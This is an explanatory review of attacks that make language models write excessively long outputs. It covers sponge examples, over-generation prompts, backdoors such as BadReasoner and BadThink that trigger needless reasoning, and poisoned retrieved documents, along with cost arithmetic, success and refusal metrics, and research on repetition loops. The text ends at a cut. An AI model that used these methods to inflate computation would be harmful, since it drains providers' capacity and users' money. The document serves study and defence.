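# Forcing Language Models into Long Outputs: Attack Success, Refusals and Lost Efficiency

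## How a model stops writing, and why length costs money

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a prompt one small piece at a time and normally stops after a few sentences or a few pages. Some inputs make it write far more than the task needs. A chatbot may repeat one line until a limit cuts it off, or a model that reasons step by step may write pages of reasoning for an easy sum. The extra text costs money, takes time and ties up hardware that other people are waiting to use. Since about 2020, security researchers have studied how someone could cause this on purpose. When an attack makes a service slow, costly or unavailable to its legitimate users, they call it denial of service, the same term they use for flooding a website with traffic.

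A model can also refuse a request, usually in a sentence or two, which saves most of the computation. But some refusals run on for pages, and some of the mechanisms behind refusals use a lot of computation themselves, so a refusal can still cost money.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, each often a word or part of one. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the text that the model reads at the next step. The vocabulary also includes an end-of-sequence token, which isn't text. The answer ends when the software picks this token, so nothing in the procedure fixes the answer's length in advance.

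An answer therefore runs past L tokens only if the end token fails to come up L times in a row. If p₁ is its probability at the first step, p₂ at the second and so on, the chance of that is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_L).

If a model had a constant 1% probability of stopping after each token, fewer than one answer in a hundred would pass 500 tokens. At 0.1%, about 60% would. In real models, the probability is near zero in mid-sentence and jumps once the answer looks complete. An attack on length therefore has to keep the model from stopping at the few places where it otherwise would, or keep the answer from ever looking complete.

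A model may never produce the end token, so services set an output cap, the most tokens it can write in one answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cap of 128,000 tokens and a context window of 1,050,000 tokens (the most text the model can handle at once, prompt and answer together). Developers can set a lower cap on each request, and most of the sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* sets it at 1,024 or 4,096. Anthropic's service labels every successful answer with the reason the model stopped. The usual reason is that the answer reached its natural end, but others include reaching the cap, filling the context window, calling an outside tool and refusing.

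A cap cuts off an answer wherever it has got to, so honest users with long tasks get incomplete answers. Developers then work around the cap. The same documentation offers them a routine that asks the model to continue each time it hits a cap of 4,096 tokens, for up to three rounds. An application that copies the routine therefore has an effective cap of 12,288 tokens. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, begins a new answer after each call, so a cap on answers limits the cost of each step but not of the whole task.

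### Reading is cheap, writing is not

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which a model handles a request. In the prefill stage, the model reads the entire prompt in one pass, which is possible because all the words are already there and processors are good at working in parallel. It stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In the decode stage, it writes the answer, and every token needs its own full pass because each depends on the one before.

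Time thus grows roughly linearly with the number of tokens written. Memory use grows too, because each new token adds an entry to the cache that stays until the answer ends.

The word "roughly" hides something. In a plain Transformer, the standard design for these models, each new token also consults every earlier entry in the cache. For a prompt of n tokens and an answer of L tokens, the number of these lookups is

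nL + L(L − 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the answer's length. Take a prompt of 100 tokens and two answers, one of 128 tokens and one of 6,019, a figure from experiments that search for inputs producing long outputs. The long answer needs 47 times as many passes and leaves 27 times as many entries in the cache, but it takes almost 900 times as many lookups. At these lengths the fixed work of each pass usually swamps the lookups, and that's why the linear approximation serves well enough. It serves less well near a cap of 128,000.

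Now the money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The two answers cost

128 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.00512

6,019 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.24076

or about half a cent against 24 cents. The prompt adds less than a tenth of a cent to either. Over a million requests the bills for output would be $5,120 and $240,760. OpenAI's *Compare models* has the same $40 for the company's most capable model and $10 for its everyday one, on which the long answer costs six cents. An answer that ran all the way to the 128,000-token cap at $40 would cost $5.12, a thousand times the short answer. A developer who had set the cap at 1,024 would never pay more than about four cents, at the price of cutting off anything legitimately longer.

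Customers pay these list prices, but the provider's own costs grow slightly differently with length. Each cache entry occupies memory until the answer ends, so memory multiplied by time grows at the same rate as the lookups, not the bill. This hardly matters on a half-empty server, but on a full one a single very long answer can keep several short ones waiting.

### Two kinds of refusal

In a safety refusal, a model declines a request because its content looks harmful or forbidden. A model may also decline a harmless request, such as one for a table with a million rows, because it is too long or impossible to fulfil. Both kinds of refusal are normally short, so they take few passes. At $40 per million tokens, a 50-token refusal costs a fifth of a cent.

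Several of Anthropic's models come with classifiers that screen for forbidden content and can refuse a request before the model writes anything. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the example of a request with 412 input tokens that is classified as cyber harm and ends with zero output tokens. Anthropic does not charge for this request. As of September 2026, it does charge for the input when the category is biology, help with building competing AI models, or extraction of the model's internal reasoning, because it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

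The saving can disappear, though. If a classifier stops a response partway through, the customer still pays for the text already written. A developer can also turn on automatic fallback, which sends a declined request to a second model. In Anthropic's example, the second model writes 264 tokens, so the refusal saves no output.

Billing for refused requests may also differ between versions of a model. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, complains that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts without consuming any tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about them and writes a refusal in prose, all of which is billed. One user's complaint is thin evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, because a model that reasons before refusing generates reasoning tokens (those that come before the final answer), and someone has to pay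 for them.

Refusals are also hard to count. Anthropic attaches its "refusal" label to decisions by classifiers, while a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. None of the named policy categories concerns size, so a refusal of an oversized request would probably arrive as ordinary text too. A count based on the label alone will miss these refusals, along with any continued refusal, in which the model declines and then goes on at length.

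### Length as the goal

An attacker who wants length succeeds if the model's answer is long, whatever it says. Better-known attacks on language models seek forbidden content, such as working malware, and succeed even if the answer containing it is brief. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), likewise distinguishes attacks that trigger excessive generation from those that produce harmful text or leak private information.

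The output of a successful attack can even be correct. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) studies small networks for battery-powered sensors, and counts an attack as successful only if the network gives the same answer as before while using much more energy. The device's owner would see correct results but a battery that keeps running out. Success rates from studies of forbidden content are therefore largely unrelated to those from studies of length. Safety training may not help much either, because there is no obvious reason to expect a model trained to decline requests for malware to decline a request for a million-row table.

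### Who attacks, and who pays

Li and colleagues assume the simplest kind of attacker, a user with black-box access, who can send prompts and see answers but can't look inside the model. This user has a limited budget and has to pay for the trials needed to find a prompt that works. The targeted service is assumed to have some protection already, such as a limit of ten requests a minute. That limit stops a user from flooding the service with requests, but it does little against infrequent requests that each take a very long time to answer.

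The attacker may instead have written a document that the model reads. Zhang and colleagues cite work on slowing reasoning models through material they retrieve or find by searching. In these attacks, an innocent user may well get a correct answer and an inflated bill.

An attack can also come from whoever supplies or helps train the model. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) considers organisations that outsource training to a third party or pool updates from many participants, which is called federated learning. A malicious participant who controls only a few of the updates can raise energy use and delay on every later input, and cleaning up the model afterwards may be too expensive for most users. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists this among the attacks that lengthen a language model's output. That classification seems too broad, because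 Cinà and colleagues report the loss of nearly all the benefit of hardware accelerators, not longer text. The survey also lists two later attacks that are more relevant here, BadReasoner and BadThink. Both plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that makes the model reason needlessly.

A supplier has white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Most academic experimenters in this area have it too. Zhang and colleagues consider this a weakness of the field, because commercial services are black boxes and researchers know much less about them.

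Who pays for a long output depends mostly on the contract. Users who pay by the token pay for their own long answers, and the provider loses capacity, which delays other users. On a free tier or a flat subscription, the provider also pays for the computation. If a visitor attacks a chatbot on a shop's website, the shop pays the model provider for every token. A service can also run out of capacity without an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and reasoning that took more computation than expected together used up the available capacity and disrupted the service, though their source is a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website.

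### From sponge examples to stalled translations

The idea is older than today's chatbots. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named it in *Sponge Examples*, which they circulated in 2020 and published in 2021. They started from the observation, quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, that two inputs of the same size can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy to process. A sponge example is an input designed to soak up as much of both as possible.

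Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe two ways sponge examples increase a model's energy use and delay. In language models, the amount of computation depends partly on the length of the sequence. In image models, some hardware saves work by skipping zeros, and a sponge example leaves few to skip. Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold on language models whose internals they could see. They also used a single input to raise a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds, without seeing its internals.

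Machine translation researchers then targeted how models stop writing. Zhang and colleagues trace this step to TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022), which made tiny changes to the source sentence that delayed the end token, so the translation ran on toward its maximum length.

The early attacks are less effective against current models. Li and colleagues note that some of them exploited the link between the separate reading and writing halves of a translation model, a division that current chatbots mostly lack. They add that newer ways of splitting text into tokens make models more tolerant of typing errors, which weakens attacks that depend on small changes to the input. Attackers still target the end token, and an observation by Raptis and Stratigopoulos may explain why. They note that in a conventional dense network, the amount of arithmetic in one pass hardly depends on the input.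 To increase the total, an attacker therefore has to increase the number of passes, which in a language model depends on when the end token comes up.

### Overthinking, drift and OWASP's wider category

Zhang and colleagues classify excessive output by whether the text still serves the task and whether it is still moving towards an end. If both are true and the model merely writes too much, they call it overthinking. Their example is a reasoning model that produces long, redundant working for 2 + 3. If either is false, they call it unbounded drift, as when a model repeats itself in a loop or several agents keep triggering one another. The distinction doesn't depend on length, so a 6,000-token output is overthinking if it consists of tedious but relevant checking, and drift if it repeats the same sentence.

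The boundary isn't always clear in practice. The survey places *ThinkTrap* under overthinking, although Li and colleagues describe outputs that loop or never terminate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks mix the two categories or shift between them, and that the scheme isn't a complete partition. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Software that detects repetition can stop a loop, but it will let through a long-winded answer that never repeats itself.

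People who run applications tend to meet this problem as part of a broader category called unbounded consumption. It is the last entry on the 2025 list of language model risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an application has this weakness when it lets users run the model excessively and without control. Inputs that provoke very long answers fit under the entry's heading of resource-intensive queries, and the entry cites the sponge paper. The category also covers floods of ordinary requests, oversized inputs, theft of a model by querying it until one can build a copy, and "denial of wallet", which means running up a pay-per-use bill until the victim can't sustain it.

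Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's ranking of LLM risks. OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The rise is weak evidence that attacks on output length are spreading, even though the new ranking rests partly on research into thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The category is too broad, and expert judgment still heavily influences the order. Prompt injection, in which an input makes a model behave as its developer never intended, ranks first but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

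## How attack success and efficiency loss are measured together

Incident rankings don't measure how much damage a single prompt can do, so researchers run experiments, each of which needs a definition of damage. *From Shield to Target* (2026), a paper on attacks against the safety filters of AI agents, defines a denial-of-service attack as a search for the input that maximises some measure of resource use, which may be output length, hidden reasoning, tool calls, time or money. Since resource use is roughly proportional to the number of tokens written, many researchers just count tokens. They can turn these counts into a score in several ways, which can rank the same two models differently.

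### Counting tokens

The simplest measure is mean length, the total number of tokens divided by the number of answers. It converts directly into money, but it doesn't show whether many answers are a little long or a few are enormous. In an invented example, one model writes 99 answers of 100 tokens and one of 128,000, while another writes 100 answers of 1,100 tokens. Their means are 1,379 and 1,100, but the two models have quite different faults. Tokenizers also differ between model families, so equal token counts needn't mean equal amounts of text.

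The length ratio compares an attacked answer with a normal one:

length ratio = tokens under attack ÷ tokens in a comparable normal answer.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey slowdown attacks on systems from chatbots to self-driving cars. Their general version of this ratio divides by the median for a set of normal inputs, matched for model, settings, hardware and kind of task. They warn against using the attacked output to choose that set, because the attack would then influence its own baseline.

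Most problems with the ratio of attacked to normal output length come from the denominator, the normal length. If an attack runs every answer to a cap of 5,000 tokens, the ratio is 20 for a model whose normal answers take 250 tokens and 5 for one whose normal answers take 1,000, even though the attacked answers are equally long. Gu and colleagues point out that once an attack reaches the cap, the ratio mostly reflects the operator's choice of cap. They cite a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. Some published ratios don't use a normal answer for comparison. ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models, has a headline figure of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. Its outputs are six or seven times as long as those from normal queries.

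The cap-saturation rate avoids the baseline altogether. For a threshold of τ tokens,

cap-saturation rate = answers longer than τ ÷ all answers.

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) uses thresholds of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. It also caps outputs at 5,000 tokens, so an answer can reach the top threshold but not exceed it. With a threshold of 1,000, the two invented models above score 1% and 100%, the opposite order from their means. The weakness is that this doesn't distinguish an answer of 1,001 tokens from one of 4,999, or a runaway loop from a long story that the user asked for.

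*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the over-generation factor, L ÷ C, where L is the number of tokens written and C is the model's nominal context window. Its tests used small models and software that let them write well past their windows, so the factor could exceed 1. Scores are hard to compare across models with different windows. An answer of 16,384 tokens scores 4 on a model with a 4,096-token window and 8 on one with a 2,048-token window. GPT-6 Astra's output cap is far smaller than its window, so even its longest possible answer, which costs about five dollars, gets a score of 0.12, which looks harmless.

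The stall rate is the share of answers that hit the cap without producing an end token. It comes closest to measuring a failure to stop, but a stalled answer might have ended ten tokens later under a higher cap. It can also duplicate another score, because Manu and colleagues set the cap at four times the context window in some tests, so an answer could reach a factor of 4 only by hitting the cap. They also define a tail length, the number of tokens after the last run of eight tokens that had not appeared before. It is the only length score that helps to separate a loop from a long but varied answer.

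### Time, energy and other users

Latency is the time a user waits. For a single answer of L tokens it is roughly

time to first token + (L − 1) × time per later token.

The same answer takes longer on a slower chip or a busier server, so Gu and colleagues want every timing reported with a count that doesn't depend on the machine, such as the number of tokens. They also ask for the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the timings. The 95th percentile is the time that only one request in twenty exceeds, and an average can hide it.

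An attack slows a product less than it slows the model if other steps also take up response time. If the model normally accounts for a fraction f of the total response time, and an attack makes the model take A times as long, the whole response takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. With f at 20%, a model that takes ten times as long makes the user wait 2.8 times as long. The attack may also delay only the attacker. When Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made half to three-quarters of the requests on a test server hostile in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

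Energy is average power multiplied by time, and the loss is the energy used under attack minus the energy used normally. Researchers often report the ratio of the two instead, which can reverse the ranking of which models are worst affected. Gu and colleagues describe a study of low-power networks for event-based sensors in which the model with the smallest ratio, 1.09, had the largest absolute increase, an estimated 808 microjoules per input, because it normally used the most energy. Energy figures also depend on the hardware, so they are hard to compare across studies.

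Throughput is the number of requests a service completes per unit of time. The loss is

1 − (throughput under attack ÷ normal throughput).

Throughput comes closest to measuring denial of service directly, provided the study states how many requests arrive, how fast and of what kind. However, it counts refusals as completed requests, so a server that refused every request in ten words would have very high throughput. Goodput, which Gu and colleagues also recommend, counts only useful requests completed successfully, but someone has to decide which requests are useful.

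### "Attack success" means two different things

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreak studies normally define the attack success rate as the share of harmful goals for which a human or automated judge finds that the model complied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that most of these studies equate safety with refusal.

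Manu and colleagues instead call an answer a success when its over-generation factor reaches a chosen level, whatever the text contains. On a model with a 4,096-token window, a 5,000-token refusal is therefore a success for an attacker who wants length, even though a jailbreaker would count it as a failure. A 60% success rate in one literature can't be usefully compared with a 40% rate in the other.

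Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the resource-attack papers in their survey report success with different metrics and assumptions. In the "Efficiency" column of the survey's tables, most attacks on ordinary language models have the entry 8,192, which looks like a token limit. Several attacks on reasoning models have multiples such as 9 or 46 instead, so the column can't be used to rank the attacks.

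### Refused or complied, short or long

Refusal and length are separate properties of an answer, so a study of both has to classify every answer by both. The table is for studies in which researchers set the threshold for "long" before looking at the results.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Cheap. Safe if the request was harmful; if it was harmless, the user goes without help. | A continued refusal. It counts as safe in most jailbreak studies, but it costs as much as any other answer of that length, and the extra text may include part of what the model declined. |
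| Complied | Cheap. Good service if the request was harmless, a safety failure if it was harmful. | Expensive. The user may have wanted the length. If the request was harmful, both kinds of attacker have succeeded. |

The safety half of each cell depends on the type of request, so a study that includes both harmful and oversized requests should fill in the table once for each type.

Separate refusal and length rates aren't enough to fill in the table either. Suppose 78% of answers are refusals and 30% are long (invented numbers). Since only 22% of answers aren't refusals, between 8% and 30% of all answers must be both refused and long. At 8%, the model complied in most of the long answers, whereas at 30% every long answer is a refusal, and training the model to refuse more often wouldn't lower the computing bill. Feiglin and colleagues count the refused-and-long answers directly, and they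 warn that a high refusal rate alone doesn't make a model robust against excessive generation.

### Expected length when some answers are refusals

Let r be the refusal rate. The mean length of all answers is then

r × (mean length of refusals) + (1 − r) × (mean length of other answers).

This follows from splitting the answers into two groups and weighting each group's mean by its size. The numbers below are invented, and the prices use the previous section's rate of $40 per million output tokens.

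If 78% of answers are refusals of 300 tokens and the other 22% run to 4,500 tokens, the expected length is

0.78 × 300 + 0.22 × 4,500 = 234 + 990 = 1,224 tokens,

or about 4.9 cents per request. The minority that isn't refused accounts for four-fifths of the tokens. Now let the refusals run to 3,000 tokens and change nothing else:

0.78 × 3,000 + 0.22 × 4,500 = 2,340 + 990 = 3,330 tokens,

or 13.3 cents. The refusal rate is the same and the bill is nearly three times as large. Finally, return to short refusals but let only 10% of answers be refusals:

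0.10 × 300 + 0.90 × 4,500 = 30 + 4,050 = 4,080 tokens,

or 16.3 cents. The model that refuses 78% of the time at length thus costs almost as much as the one that hardly refuses at all.

Compared with a model that never refuses and always writes 4,500 tokens, the saving per request is r multiplied by the difference between the mean lengths of refusals and other answers, so it is zero if those lengths are equal. The saving is 3,276 tokens in the first case and 1,170 in the second.

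This may not be a reliable causal estimate, because a model may well refuse the requests that would have produced the longest answers. In that case, the 4,500-token answers come from the easier requests, and the true saving is larger than the formula suggests. To measure it properly, researchers would have to run the same requests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

Expected length is also an imperfect measure of expected computation, because the number of cache lookups grows faster than length. In the first case, ignoring the prompt, the mixture of 300-token and 4,500-token answers needs about three times as many lookups per request as answers that are all 1,224 tokens long. The mean length is enough to calculate the customer's bill, but a provider short of memory needs to know the whole distribution of lengths.

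### Settings that move the score

Lowering the cap to 1,000 tokens in the first case reduces the expected length from 1,224 tokens to 454 and the cap-saturation rate at 3,000 tokens to zero, although the model is unchanged. If the refusals would also have run to 3,000 tokens, every answer now stops at 1,000, and the refusal rate does not affect output length. The savings come from truncating answers, which Gu and colleagues treat as a shift from an availability failure to a failure of usefulness. They recommend reporting how often the system truncates an answer or turns a request away. They call the rate at which it turns requests away a "refusal rate", which can be confused with the rate of safety refusals.

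Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it picks the next one. At a high temperature the same prompt may get a short answer on one try and a very long one on the next, so the number of tries starts to matter. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first had 392 answers per prompt to choose from and the second had one. In their own tests on two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. More prompts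 had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one, which made them more likely to succeed at least once over repeated tries.

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once makes sense for harmful content, because an attacker can keep the one answer that worked. This suits length much less well, because the provider has to compute every try, including the short ones, so the total compute depends on the mean length over all tries. Manu and colleagues plot the highest over-generation factor that each prompt reached in ten tries. This helps show how much over-generation a prompt can cause, but it can't be used to estimate the compute needed for a thousand uses. Feiglin and colleagues ran open models at a temperature of 1 and commercial ones at their providers' defaults. They acknowledge that this leaves it unclear how much of the variation in length comes from the prompts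 and how much from the sampling.

The refusal judge is another source of error, and an awkward one. Any judge misses some real cases and raises some false alarms, so the rate it reports is

(hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%, even though the systems are equally safe, because the judge errs differently on each. These figures imply that it detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and 90% on the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of failed attacks as successes. Output length may make this problem worse. Earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues found that measured jailbreak success falls as the tested model writes more tokens, and Chouldechova's team thinks changing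 judge error is a plausible reason.

Feiglin and colleagues publish the instructions for their refusal judge, the language model GPT-5-mini. The judge is given the answer but not the request, so it may treat a list of 200 riddles as complete when the user wanted 1,250. The instructions count partial fulfilment as refusal, but the paper's description does not count a disclaimer followed by substantive work as refusal. Many long answers could fall under either rule. The judge also gives safety refusals and refusals of oversized requests the same label. The researchers had people check 100 of the labels and found high agreement, which is reassuring about typical answers but less so about the rare, very long ones.

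A judge that mislabels answers doesn't change the overall expected length. In the first invented case, 100 answers would include 78 refusals of 300 tokens and 22 other answers of 4,500. If the judge mislabels five of the long answers as refusals, the refusal rate rises to 83% and the mean refusal length rises from 300 tokens to 553, but the total is still 122,400 tokens. Because the error moves long answers into the refusal group, a study could report a problem with continued refusals that is only a labeling error.

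Finding a prompt that works also uses resources. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who pays for every trial, and so aims for output length per token spent rather than length alone. Manu and colleagues say that training one of their two attack programs takes many long trial answers from the target model, but their success rates don't account for those answers. Suppose a search uses 2 million output tokens, and the resulting prompt adds 4,000 tokens each time it is sent (invented numbers again). The added load matches the search only after 500 uses. If the operator blocks the prompt after ten uses, it will have added only 40,000 tokens, although the search itself will also have loaded the service if the attacker ran it there. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the resources used to develop an attack separately from those used in each attempt, counting failed attempts, and converting both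 the attacker's and the victim's use to a common unit such as money. Most of the papers they survey report only the victim's resource use.

### What a joint report should contain

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring resource attacks at three levels: output length and latency for the model, processor and memory use (including peak memory where possible) for the hardware, and throughput for the service. They recommend that studies report at least one measure from each level whenever they can. This is sensible because each level shows effects that the others don't. A server can, for instance, keep individual waits acceptable while handling fewer users overall.

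The proposal has no measure of refusal. A model that declined every request in a sentence would do very well on all three levels, and a defence that worked by making the model useless would look like a triumph. Gu and colleagues' own list of what to report covers the attacker's access, the cost measure, the baseline, the effect on the wider system and any defences in place, and it doesn't include safety refusals either. Chouldechova and colleagues cover judges and success rates carefully but not cost. Putting the three together, a joint report would need at least:

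- the requests, with harmful, oversized and ordinary ones scored separately, and the rule for telling a safety refusal from a refusal of an oversized request;
- the model version, the cap, the temperature, the number of tries per prompt and how the study combined them;
- the number of answers in each of the four cells of the table, with the mean, median and 95th-percentile length in each;
- the normal baseline, with the increase in tokens as well as the ratio;
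- the judge's error rates, split by model and by answer length;
- hardware use, and other users' waiting times and goodput under a stated load;
- the attacker's search cost and cost per attempt;
- any limits or monitors that were running, and how many answers they cut short.

Few studies will do all of this, and anyone testing a commercial model from outside can't measure the hardware and service items. It would be easier, and almost as helpful, for researchers to publish one row per answer with the request type, refusal label, token count and reason the model stopped. Readers could then choose their own length threshold, fill in the table and recompute the expected length. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct published success rates because the studies hadn't logged their results in enough detail, so they had to run new experiments.

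## Theory and studies of model internals: why output fails to end

All of these scores depend on when the model generates the end token. Theorists have treated this timing as random. Experimenters have searched small models for the parts that keep text going, or have retrained models to stop later.

### If the chance of stopping were constant

Let h be the chance that the end token comes up at any given step, and suppose it never changes. Let M be the mean number of steps, counting the end token itself. There is always a first step. With probability 1 − h the answer then goes on, and because h is still the same, it needs another M steps on average. So

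M = 1 + (1 − h)M,

which gives M = 1/h.

If h, the chance that an answer ends at each token, is 1/128, the mean length is 128 tokens. Cutting h to 1/6,000 raises the mean to 6,000, so a drop of less than one percentage point, from 0.78% to 0.017%, makes answers 47 times as long on average. The share of answers longer than 5,000 tokens rises from about one in 10¹⁷ to 43%. A cap of C tokens lowers the mean to (1 − (1 − h)^C)/h, so a cap of 1,024 leaves the first mean at 128 tokens and reduces the second to 941.

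Real models hardly ever stop in mid-sentence, so suppose instead that an answer can stop only at the end of each 20-token sentence, with probability q. The mean length is then 20/q tokens. Raising it from 128 tokens to 6,000 requires q to fall from 16% to 0.33%, which changes only one prediction in twenty, the one at the end of each sentence.

The chance of stopping also depends on what the model has already written. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of stopping after its first sentence, a 5% chance after its second if it gets that far, and so on, halving each time. These chances add up to only 20%, and 81% of answers never end. In a real model the chance must stop falling at some point, but a floor of one in a million per token still means a million tokens on average. A chance of stopping that falls as the answer gets longer is therefore much worse than a low but steady chance h, and repetition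 seems to cause such a fall.

### Words that many others lead to

An early theory, from Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, replaces the language model with a Markov chain, which picks each word based only on the one before it. The end token is an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but never leave. If every word leads to the end token with the same probability h, the mean length is again 1/h. They attributed repetition to words with high inflow, meaning that the probabilities of reaching them from all other words have a large sum. After leaving such a word, the chain soon returns to it and may take the same path again. They derived an upper bound on repetition that rises with inflow and falls as the end token becomes likelier. When they merged high-inflow word pairs into single vocabulary entries, their models repeated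 themselves less.

High inflow may not be the actual cause, though. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeat in the training text worked about as well as merging all high-inflow pairs. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs didn't help.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, had each of 17 open models repeatedly pick its most likely next token, given only the last two tokens, from 96 random starts. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, the most common endpoint was a high-inflow word. But these endpoints were common words, and their inflow was unusually high for their frequency in only one of the 13 models.

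In a comparison of seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models, all trained on the same text, six reached the line break more often than any other token. The Pythia models then stayed on it, while the GPT-Neo models moved on to other tokens. The training text may therefore determine which token a model tends to reach, while something else about the model determines whether it can move on. These results are far from describing a chatbot, since nine tokens of preceding text are enough to change them.

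### Loops that strengthen themselves

Unlike a Markov chain, a real language model has a record of how often a sentence has already appeared. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues fed a 750-million-parameter model sentences repeated up to 100 times and measured each word's probability. After a sentence had appeared once, more than 90% of its words became more likely. The probability kept rising with each repetition until it levelled off, and it rose faster for sentences that were initially more likely. Greedy decoding produces such sentences because it always picks the most likely token. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in speech models.

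These experiments put an upper limit on h, although they didn't measure it. The probabilities at each step add up to 100%, so once the repeated token reaches 99.9%, the end token can have at most 0.1%.

One known part of the mechanism involves attention heads, the components that look back over earlier text. Some of them, called induction heads, specialise in copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how they work. If A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, the head finds the earlier A and makes B more likely. To score a head, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 tokens repeated twice. The score is the average attention the head gives, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

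Models need this ability to reuse a name or follow an example, so engineers can't just remove it. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching off induction heads easily broke Llama 3.1 8B. The paper proposes a still unconfirmed hypothesis that these heads detect a pattern and then activate "repetition neurons" later in the model. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the locations of the heads and neurons in three small models and found that they overlap only partly.

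Repetitive loops may not all have the same mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and greedy decoding fell into repetition 82% of the time. They then made the models produce the same loops by showing them the repeated passage twice. The output was identical, but the models' confidence was high from the start after ordinary text, whereas it began low and grew after the copied passage. One attention head pushed strongly towards the loop in the first case and against it in the second. A fix for one kind of loop may therefore not work on the other.

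### Getting stuck for want of anything better

Models may also repeat themselves when they have nothing else to output. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for 25 answers to trivia questions that had at most 15. Small models mostly repeated facts, and larger ones made them up. When asked about people who don't exist, Pythia models with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, and larger ones more than 30%. Models trained to follow instructions produced the end token more readily, and Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject. But as an answer went on, even the best models shifted from correct facts to invented ones and finally to repetition.

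Loops have reappeared with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same passage at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had learned from. The smaller model looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest.

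Pipis and colleagues explain that the small model loops because it learned imperfectly from its teacher. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the right step from four wrong ones, training spreads the 70% over all five, at 14% each. Starting over is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. The researchers produced loops this way in small models trained to find paths through a branching graph. A higher temperature breaks the loop, but the right step still has too little probability, so the answers remain longer than necessary.

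It is unclear how far these findings apply to large commercial models. The studies of attention heads and neurons used models with at most a few billion parameters, and small models loop more. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), switching on internal features linked to repetition affected GPT-2 small more strongly than two larger models. Pipis and colleagues suspect that a hard enough problem would make any model loop, but the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters. There are also very few studies of long answers that don't repeat. Zhang and colleagues found that research on model internals has concentrated on simple failures, with little work on verbose reasoning.

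### Non-halting queries

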